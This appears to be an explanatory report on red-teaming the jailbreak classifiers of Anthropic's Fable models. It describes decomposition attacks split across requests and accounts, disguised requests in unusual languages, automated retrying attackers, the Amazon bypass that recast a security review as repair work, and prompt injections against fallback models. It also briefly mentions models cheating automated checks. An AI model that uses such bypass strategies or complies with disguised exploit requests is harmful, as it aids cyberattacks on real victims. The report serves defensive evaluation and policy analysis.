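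The published countermeasure is a stateful defence, which records a user's past requests and answers and checks them together for misuse. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) extends this to attacks spread over several accounts. In a test with 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, its monitor caught 85% of attack campaigns while wrongly flagging 4.3% of the 27,200 benign conversations. A standard monitor had to flag 9% to catch as many campaigns. The stateful monitor also caught campaigns after fewer harmful steps.

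That is a real improvement, but flagging one in 23 honest conversations would still be a lot for a popular product. The company also has to store and compare its customers' conversations. The paper concludes that stateful monitoring helps without solving the problem. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that, if attackers can retry, a defence can't combine strong protection with few false alarms without further evidence or controls, such as a reliable way to link accounts.

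### Unusual forms of text

A classifier is most reliable on text that resembles its training examples. The main model is usually larger and trained on a wider range of text, so it may be able to process a rare language or an odd format that the classifier has hardly seen. A disguise helps an attacker only if the classifier misses the request and the main model can still interpret it well enough to give a good answer.

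Companies try to close the gap by adding translated, paraphrased and disguised examples to the training data. Probes may also help, since they use the main model's internal processing of the text. Anthropic measured how often Fable 5 gave harmless responses in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, but that doesn't show how well a separate cybersecurity classifier works in those languages.

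The extra training data has to include harmless text in the same unusual forms. Otherwise the classifier may learn to treat strange-looking text as a warning sign, and flag people who switch between languages or paste in garbled computer logs. An average false-positive rate could easily hide this. If 1% of harmless traffic were in an unusual form and the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of it, the overall false-positive rate would rise by at most 0.02 percentage points.

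### Long agent sessions

In a long agent session, all the evidence may be in one place, but it is a small fraction of the session. An agent might read hundreds of files and run dozens of commands, with only a few lines that reveal what the work is for.

Anthropic responded by weighting its classifier training towards long tasks. Some outside evidence suggests this helped. 10a Labs, another testing company, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware from a model with these safeguards. It found that the classifiers detected risky keywords and also the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces appeared together.

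The main model can also take earlier requests into account. In one test, a simulated user asked Mythos 5 for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what the user had already put together through the earlier ones. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was less dependable, and reviewers found that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A company therefore can't assume that this judgement will carry over from one version to the next.

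Long sessions also give a classifier more chances to flag honest work by mistake. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 500-step session has about a 39% chance of at least one interruption. Interrupting a long session also does more damage than interrupting a single question, because a weaker model has to take over a half-finished job without Fable's reasoning.

### Automated repetition

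An attacker who is blocked learns that an attempt has failed, and a program can use that information immediately in the next one. If the classifier stays the same while the attacker keeps adjusting, the attacker may eventually find even a small gap.

Anthropic tests this by giving an attacking model without safety training up to 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker learns when it has been blocked and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Participants in the Fable 5 bug bounty couldn't go back after a block and had no programmatic access for highly automated attacks. Anthropic cites both limits as reasons to be cautious about the bounty's results.

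A company can penalise failed attempts by closing or suspending accounts or by charging for blocked requests. It can also group similar requests to look for an attacker trying variations until one works. But many honest people also make similar requests, so finding a cluster isn't enough, as *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out. The company still has to work out whether the cluster is an attack.

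Developers can also retrain the classifier as soon as someone finds a gap. According to Anthropic, the classifier it trained after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms for programmers. Hiding blocks would deprive attackers of feedback, but it would have the same drawbacks for honest users as Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

### Why a completed task is stronger evidence than one answer

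An attacker who wants a single answer has to get past the safeguards once. For a long task, the main model has to keep complying and recover from its own mistakes, while the classifier has to keep missing the growing evidence. UK AISI's testers got single answers from Fable 5 within hours, but hadn't reliably obtained complete long tasks before launch.

A technique that gets past the safeguards 95% of the time at each step would almost always work in a one-question demonstration, but it would complete a 40-step task only about 13% of the time if the steps are independent. If the attacker can retry each blocked step once, this rises to about 90%. A test that forbids retries can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it would be against an automated attacker.

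A completed task is also easier to verify than an answer, which can look expert and still be wrong. An attacker who has to work out which answers are right needs much of the skill the model was supposed to provide. In Anthropic's automated tests, the attacking model works in a sealed environment, and a program checks whether the attack reached its goal. Anthropic also uses a separate grader to catch models that pass the check by cheating.

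Testers in biology have no equally safe way to check a finished weapon, so they rely more on grading written answers. A single answer can sometimes be dangerous even if the jailbreak never works again, for example if it reveals a serious, unknown flaw in widely used software.

### Why one universal jailbreak matters more than many narrow ones

Most of the effort in a jailbreak goes into finding it. Suppose an attack needs help with eight restricted tasks, and a jailbreak for each task takes five days to find. The attacker needs 40 days, and the company may fix the first jailbreaks before the last is ready. A universal jailbreak that takes 20 days to find covers all eight tasks, and the attacker can reuse it on the next target until the company fixes it. Someone with little skill could also use it if the finder shared it. This is why Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently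 getting accurate harmful information.

The number of known jailbreaks is a poor measure of risk, because ten techniques that each unlock one simple task may help an attacker less than one that works throughout a field.

However, this distinction holds only if narrow jailbreaks continue to take a lot of work. Trajectory Labs' successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were task-specific and took substantial manual effort, although the general idea of splitting up a task applies much more widely. An automated attacker that could easily do that work for any new task would have most of the advantages of a universal jailbreak without finding one.

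## What red-teamers achieved against these safeguards

Before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic expected the model's cybersecurity classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though it didn't expect them to be perfect. It also promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. It published the results of eight tests, seven of them by outsiders, in the model's system card.

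Most testers worked from a common set of tasks, which included exploiting software flaws, building ransomware and worms, and breaking into a target system. In the table, "Opus 4.8 variant" means Opus 4.8 running behind safeguards very similar to Fable's.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Single answers, and sometimes several steps of an agent task, but no reliable complete long task |
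| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 variant | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 variant | About ten days on two lines of attack | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
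| 10a Labs | Probably the Opus 4.8 variant | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 variant | Not published | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers |

### Most of the hours went into Opus 4.8

Most of the recorded effort came from the public bounty, which Anthropic ran with Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, but the same text classifier guarded both models. A probe reads one particular model's activations, so Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8, using the same data. Only people who passed a verification check could enter the private contest and attack Fable 5 itself.

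A failed attack on Opus 4.8 is only limited evidence that the same attack would fail on Fable. Fable is the more capable model, so it might give a useful answer to a disguised request that only confuses Opus. The two probes may also miss different attacks. Anthropic believes the two sets of defences are similar, but it lists the difference among its reasons for caution.

Anthropic didn't mention the substitution in its launch announcement. In a passage about Fable's classifiers, it said the bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. Most readers would have assumed that testers spent those hours attacking Fable.

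The thousand hours of testing averaged only 36 seconds for each of the 100,000 attempts, which is too short to plan a ransomware attack. Many attempts were probably slight variations on earlier ones or quick tries by people who soon gave up. At the same pace, the 2,000 private submissions would have taken about 20 hours in total. The vetted participants may have worked more slowly and carefully, but Anthropic didn't publish their hours.

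Participants in both contests could write their own system prompt, use extra tools and send several prompts in one session. But they couldn't automate their attacks through the API or go back after a block, while any developer who paid for Fable on launch day could do both.

According to Penligent, a security vendor, Anthropic said three days after the launch that the US government, UK AISI, private companies and its own staff had red-teamed Fable for thousands of hours. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cybersecurity tasks. The human efforts in the table for which Anthropic gave a time total only just over 1,100 hours, counting a day as eight hours of one person's work, and nearly all of those hours were spent testing Opus 4.8. The system card contains no results from the US government. Much of the testing that Anthropic cited in its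 defence therefore has no published results that outsiders could examine.

### How far the experts got

UK AISI got furthest against Fable itself. It could test the launch version of the safeguards however it liked, using manual and automated jailbreaking methods and probing by cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable to carry out several harmful steps in a row as an agent, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long task. They were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model.

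The results are mixed when compared with Anthropic's prediction of "several days". The classifiers lasted only hours against someone who wanted single answers. Against long tasks, they held for the two or three days UK AISI had before the launch, but testing ended at about the point when it was becoming long enough to assess the prediction. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and launched without knowing how much longer it would take to complete one.

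UK AISI warned against using its times to compare Fable with other models. It had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, which it hadn't tested in this way before. Some of the two days presumably went into building reusable tools, so a second attack of the same kind might be faster.

The unnamed partner, which also tested the launch version, found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences, with or without a jailbreak. This seems to contradict UK AISI's result, but all 30 of the partner's jailbreaks were already public, so Anthropic could have trained the classifiers against them. UK AISI developed its own. The two results suggest that copying a jailbreak from the internet wouldn't have worked on Fable in June, but that a skilled team could build a new one for single questions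 in an afternoon. The first finding matters because most would-be attackers can only copy jailbreaks.

Trajectory Labs had the most complete success, though against the Opus 4.8 variant. It got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox, one of the harder tasks. It had developed its attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to Anthropic's changes in the launch version. Its jailbreaks for several simpler tasks didn't work on other tasks. It spent about five more days using Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a published attack technique, and got some single answers and limited progress on agent tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

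Anthropic said at launch that it had not yet seen a jailbreak of its production system succeed on "more complex and realistic tasks". This is consistent with the Firefox result only because Trajectory Labs attacked a stand-in rather than the production system. The stand-in also limited what the attack could achieve. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 completed Firefox exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8, so the same jailbreak would have been far more useful if it had worked on Fable. Anthropic didn't report whether anyone tried it on Fable.

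The other two companies were less successful. 10a Labs used established techniques and got no ransomware. ALICE couldn't get the model to complete any of its tasks, but it found that the classifiers were inconsistent about borderline dual-use requests. Such inconsistency is to be expected, since similar requests on either side of a threshold can get opposite results.

### From minutes to days

In 2025, UK AISI reported that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to hours as companies strengthened their safeguards. The June results appear to continue that trend, since more than two days of work on Fable 5 hadn't produced a universal jailbreak for long tasks.

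Part of the improvement comes from a stricter definition of success. The universal jailbreaks that OpenAI's testers found in GPT-5.3-Codex had to work on only six requests, while Anthropic's claim in June was about long agent tasks. UK AISI's first jailbreak of Fable took a few hours and got answers in more than one area of hacking, so it might have counted as universal, or partly universal, under a definition like OpenAI's. The findings of a universal jailbreak for one model and none for the other may therefore come from different tests.

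Time is still a more useful measure than the number of attempts, because it can be converted into a price. If a specialist charges $2,000 a day (an invented figure), five days of work cost $10,000. A ransomware gang could easily afford that for a jailbreak it could use against many victims, but the price would be much less attractive if Anthropic detected the jailbreak within days and the gang had to pay again. The protection provided by requiring five days of expert work therefore depends on how quickly Anthropic detects a successful jailbreak, which none of these tests measured.

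### An attacker that never gets tired

Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training, was tested against models behind their usual cybersecurity safeguards. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short attack tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%. It succeeded on 5% against Fable 5. Because the attacker and the tasks were the same each time, this comparison is fairer than any between human teams, and it is good evidence that Fable's classifiers were much stronger than Anthropic's earlier ones.

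It is less clear what the 5% means for an actual attacker. The tasks were mostly simple, and some involved little more than encrypting files on a remote server. Because some were so simple and dual-use, Anthropic didn't consider the remaining successes a sign of significant weakness. The 5% is an average, so it could mean that attacks always succeed on a few easy tasks and never on the rest, or that they succeed about one time in 20 on every task. The second case is far more worrying, because an attacker who ran the program 20 times on the same task would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

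The test may also have been too easy on the classifiers. Anthropic had trained them on attacks from its own automated red-teaming systems, so the test attacks may have resembled the training data. The attacker was also a weaker model than its target, and criminals can now download stronger ones. But the test was too hard on the classifiers in another way, because the automated attacker could continue however often it was blocked. A real attacker who made hundreds of calls from one account and was repeatedly blocked would risk losing the account.

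### What a run of failures proves

In the private bounty, 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreak. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 2,000 fail is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.15%, so the result rules out higher success rates with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives approximately the same limit.

At a success rate of 0.15% per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The private bounty results therefore can't rule out that the defence would probably fail against one persistent attacker using a script.

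The 78% is a worst case consistent with the data, not a forecast. A forecast requires an assumption about how likely each value of *p* was before the test. If every value from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts after *n* failures is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), or about 33% for 1,000 further attempts after 2,000 failures. Good reason to think beforehand that the classifiers were strong would lower this figure.

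The table shows how the bound changes with the size of the test. The last column gives the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts if the true rate equals the bound.

| Failures with no success | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 78% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

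The last row matches the public bounty, in which about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak. This result is less reassuring than it would otherwise be, because the attempts were not independent and the participants were not attacking Fable.

The submissions weren't independent, because people repeat themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people made the 2,000 private submissions, 100 each, and that each person either had an approach that could work or didn't. The sample size is then 20, not 2,000. If all 20 people failed, up to 14% of similar people could still succeed. If a criminal group hires ten such people, and each independently has a 14% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 78%.

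Attackers also learn as they work. An attacker might fail 300 times while working out how the classifier behaves, then find a technique that works nine times in ten. A contest in which everyone stopped after 250 attempts would record a success rate of zero and miss that technique. In UK AISI's test, the testers similarly got nothing at first, then single answers, then several steps in a row. Their success rate changed as they worked, so there was no fixed rate to estimate.

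Motivation also affects the results. A bounty pays for success, so people tend to leave when success looks unlikely. The private contest proved so hard that Anthropic switched to paying participants by the hour to keep them engaged. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from people who had stopped trying seriously, whereas a criminal who expects a large ransom has a better reason to keep going.

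Some of these effects work against the attacker. Anthropic can retrain a classifier or close an account during a real attack, so a technique that is nearly ready may stop working before anyone uses it. Real attackers also have to worry about being caught, which invited testers usually don't. But the failures in June give no reliable upper limit on what a determined attacker could do. By the end of the month, Amazon researchers had reported a bypass of their own, though Anthropic found that less capable models could produce the same results.

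### The September tests of Fable 5.1

Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs attacked the new model itself, Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. According to Anthropic's system card, Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

It did report 11 possible breaks across four tasks, and Anthropic rejected all of them after reading the transcripts. In one, Fable had found a flaw and fixed it, which Anthropic allows. The other ten were the sessions in which the testers had split the work into permissible requests. Six led to no working exploit, and four produced one only with a weaker model's help.

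Whether the safeguards failed in those four sessions depends on what they are supposed to prevent. They stopped Fable from answering forbidden requests every time. But if they are meant to stop people from using Fable to make exploits, the answer depends on how much Fable contributed. Anthropic expects that weaker models would have done about as well without Fable. This is plausible for well-known flaws such as Log4Shell, the target in one of the sessions, but Anthropic did not test it. A test would have had the same people spend the same time on the same tasks with only the weaker model.

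10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts, some written by hand and some automated, and got nothing that it could have turned into a weapon. Gray Swan used its own automated attacker, Shade, which it had trained on a range of red-teaming strategies, including ones from its contests. On 24 pieces of code with known flaws, Shade got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, both of which Anthropic permits, but never to write a working exploit. Shade also got useful answers to two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

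Shade's results are some of the better evidence for Fable 5.1, because an outside company built the attacker and wrote the tasks. But the samples are small, and no successes on 100 harmful questions is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. An attacker that adapts to the classifier over weeks might succeed more often.

Anthropic also repeated its own automated test, with eight runs per model. Beforehand, it had isolated the test environment better, removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven and upgraded the program that checks for cheating. The attacker succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5, which is no real difference. Because the tasks had changed, the new figures can't be compared with the 5% from June.

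The lack of change is encouraging because Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks much less defensive work than Fable 5 did. A company can easily reduce false positives by letting more attacks through, but if resistance to the automated attacker stayed the same while false positives fell, the classifier probably became more accurate. Anthropic's biology update in August lacked this kind of paired evidence on false positives and resistance to attacks.

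Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. It gave the example of a jailbreak that is easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack, universal and available on a model that gives high uplift. A universal jailbreak known only to one skilled team might not qualify, since other attackers couldn't easily find it. The statement is therefore weaker than a claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak.

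### Attacks that succeeded against the fallback model

Other tests of Fable 5.1 found that rerouting creates a risk for honest users. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping that someone else's AI agent will read and obey them. The victim is the agent's user, who may not have asked for anything risky.

In Anthropic's test of web browsing with Fable 5.1, 21 of the 29 successful injections worked against a fallback model, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. In another Anthropic test, every successful attack was against a fallback model. The main model had become better at ignoring hidden instructions, but the older model that took over was easier to fool.

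A user who chooses Fable partly because it resists such attacks can therefore lose some of that protection when a classifier fires. Suppose the security consultant's agent is reading web pages about a flaw when the classifier sends the session to Opus 4.8. The agent keeps reading strangers' pages, but it now runs on a model that is more likely to follow instructions in them. Blocking the request would avoid this but leave the job unfinished. A more resistant fallback model would also help, but in cybersecurity Anthropic chose Opus 4.8 because it is worse at hacking than Anthropic's newer models. In the browsing test, an additional safeguard in Anthropic's software stopped all the attacks that succeeded without it, so users who keep it on are much less exposed.

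### Much less evidence in biology

The jailbreak tests in the June table and their September successors all concern cybersecurity. The long red-teaming programmes reported by Sharma et al. and Cunningham et al. tested narrower weapons classifiers on older models, so their results may not hold for the broader biology classifier that Anthropic built for Fable and has since retrained.

Anthropic found that, without the production safeguards, the main model, Mythos 5.1, responded appropriately less often than Mythos 5 in simulated conversations about biological weapons. The safeguards reduced the problem, but the classifier has to catch more of the cases that the model doesn't refuse.

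In the June system card, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting the unprotected model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the model's weights. Red-teaming the classifier wouldn't reveal that risk, since someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without the classifier. Anthropic added that it didn't think such states were prioritizing an attempt of this kind.

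### UK AISI's absence from the later tests

UK AISI, the team that got furthest against Fable 5, does not appear in the jailbreak tests of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that UK AISI had no part in testing it before release. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests.

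This makes the September results look better than they might have otherwise. Without UK AISI and Trajectory Labs, the June results would also have shown almost no successful attacks. UK AISI was already improving its attack in June, and the September system card doesn't report whether the improved version succeeded against Fable 5 or was tried on Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs are also Anthropic contractors, while UK AISI is a government body that decided for itself what to test. The contractors still reported awkward findings, but a company can choose its contractors and their tasks.

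UK AISI tested version 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the institute's work under alignment, which concerns how the model itself behaves, and not under cybersecurity. An alignment test doesn't establish how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks.

Version 5.2 needs fresh evidence. Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally strong as version 5.1's, but they blocked less than half as many requests in the early tests that Pogorelec reported. Some of the requests that now get through were probably false alarms that a better classifier now allows. Blocking others may have been part of the safety margin that made small tricks useless in June. The June and September testers attacked the earlier safeguards, so their failures don't show how much of that margin is left.

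## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and the grading of jailbreaks

Anthropic itself judged how serious the red-teamers' findings were before it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government acted on a finding from researchers at Amazon, and Fable went offline for 19 days. Anthropic and the government mostly agreed on what the researchers had done but disagreed on how dangerous it was. The industry had no accepted way to measure that danger, and Anthropic has since proposed one.

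### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak shortly after the launch. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic concluded that Fable hadn't written some of the answers the hacker posted, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic said the technique, which works on nearly all language models, got the model to continue after it had refused but didn't affect the separate classifiers. The company also reviewed recent use more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

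The point about authorship is plausible, since some of the answers may have come from Opus 4.8. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and could find only misuse it knew how to recognise. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", but he didn't discuss what anyone had gained by bypassing it.

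### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert to have done so. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but did so when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

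Anthropic describes the outcome slightly differently, saying that Fable identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Both accounts may refer to the same output, because a script that tests a fix often has to try the attack the fix is meant to stop.

Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass. Defenders need a model that can repair a file, explain why the repair matters and check that it works. But an attacker could also use this help, since a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this in principle but argues that an attacker would still have to work backwards from the repair and build the exploit, and so would gain little over someone who used Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

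### The order of June 12

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Reports differ on Amazon's role. A White House official told Wired that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the Treasury secretary on Friday about Fable's vulnerabilities, but the Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised broader concerns about frontier models, not about Anthropic in particular.

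The two sides also describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

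The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable or Mythos. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government apparently intended this. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by Mowshowitz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him on a call that evening that the model couldn't remain available under the order.

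The legal basis was uncertain. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, an export control expert said the Commerce Department had never before used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Other experts pointed out that companies don't generally export AI models. Customers use them remotely, and the export regulations don't control remote access.

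### Why the government acted

In his letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller explanation the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that, according to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's full hacking abilities. He said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks rejected the idea that a bypass could be minor if it let people operate a cyberweapon.

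Other officials also blamed Anthropic's response. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort" after hours of failed appeals. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access.

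Semafor reported another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. According to Mowshowitz, The Verge later found that the concern came from a brief incident weeks earlier.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, because applying that standard generally would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

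The government was applying a somewhat different standard. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that in April UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. GPT-5.5 was still available in June. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. The government was therefore reacting mainly to the abilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block, while Anthropic was pointing to how little of those abilities jailbreaking had exposed.

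### Does it matter that other models can do it too?

Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify them too. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Anthropic had already said on June 12 that other public models could find these vulnerabilities without any bypass. Dozens of security professionals took a similar view in an open letter to the government, calling Anthropic's models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

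If Anthropic's results are right, the demonstration gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, which is a strong reason to think the Amazon report itself revealed no new danger. But the results don't show what the same technique would have produced on harder code.

Anthropic called the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed minor and relatively simple, so they may have been too easy to reveal Fable's advantage over weaker models. As an invented example, suppose a weak model finds 95% of easy flaws and 5% of hard ones, while a strong model finds 98% and 60%. On ten easy flaws, the weak model would find 9.5 on average and the strong one 9.8, which is almost no difference. On ten hard flaws, the weak model would find 0.5 on average and the strong one 6.

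Mowshowitz illustrates the objection with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, which has still escaped even though it hasn't hurt anyone. He doesn't think there was such an escape here, and he proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't. Some people would attack it using Fable and the Amazon technique, without knowing where the flaw was, and others would use the weaker models. If the people with Fable did better, the technique would have provided uplift.

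Anthropic said the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos-level models. But the tests it described covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, and they measured only whether other models could get the same results. They did not measure speed, cost or reliability, all of which would matter to an attacker who has to search a lot of software.

So the government had good reason to ask for something like Mowshowitz's experiment, and perhaps for a short pause while someone ran it. It had a much weaker case for a worldwide suspension, and hardly any for including Mythos 5. Approved Mythos users could already use the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new.

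### The return and the new classifier

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of users. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases, Fable might give information that wasn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the block rate as 99.9%, but Anthropic claimed "over 99%". A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts misses ten times as many as one that blocks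 99.9%.

Both figures apply to a single known technique. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, the classifier recognises the request but does not change Fable's ability to find the flaws. Someone who presented the same work differently enough might still get past the classifier.

Anthropic also reported that researchers from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had suspended the model. Its researchers' praise for the old safeguards suggests that the department didn't suspend Fable because it had found the model's defences to be weak in general. However, the public knows the researchers' opinion only through Anthropic and hasn't seen the tests or results behind it.

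The new classifier flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted in June that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic later lifted much of the restriction by letting all users of Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. By September, users were therefore allowed to do most of what the Amazon researchers had needed workarounds to do with Fable 5 in June.

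Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. The government's intervention also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

### Criticism of both sides

Much of the criticism of the government was about how it reached its decision. CNAS argued that officials had no established process for receiving a jailbreak report, reproducing the jailbreak and testing it on other models before choosing a response. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He also pointed out that the office that had stopped Fable was allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China.

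Moussouris compared the order with the 2013 export controls on "intrusion software", which governments worded so broadly that they also covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. She had spent years helping negotiate exemptions for defensive work.

Some people suspected a political motive because Anthropic had refused earlier that year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection.

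Critics of Anthropic thought it had helped bring the order on itself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that two days before the order, Amodei had cited Mythos as the "emblematic example" of the dangers of frontier AI and called for mandatory third-party testing. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, agreed that Anthropic had heightened tensions in Washington, but still considered the order a significant escalation of government control.

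Anthropic could believe without contradiction that Mythos was dangerous and that this bypass was harmless. But officials with little time had to rely largely on the word of the company with the most to lose that the bypass was harmless. Mowshowitz thought the government's case was nonsense, but still believed that Anthropic should have taken Fable down while it argued, because refusing was too politically risky for a company in its position.

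### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale was meant to give companies and governments common terms for discussing jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
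|---|---|---|---|
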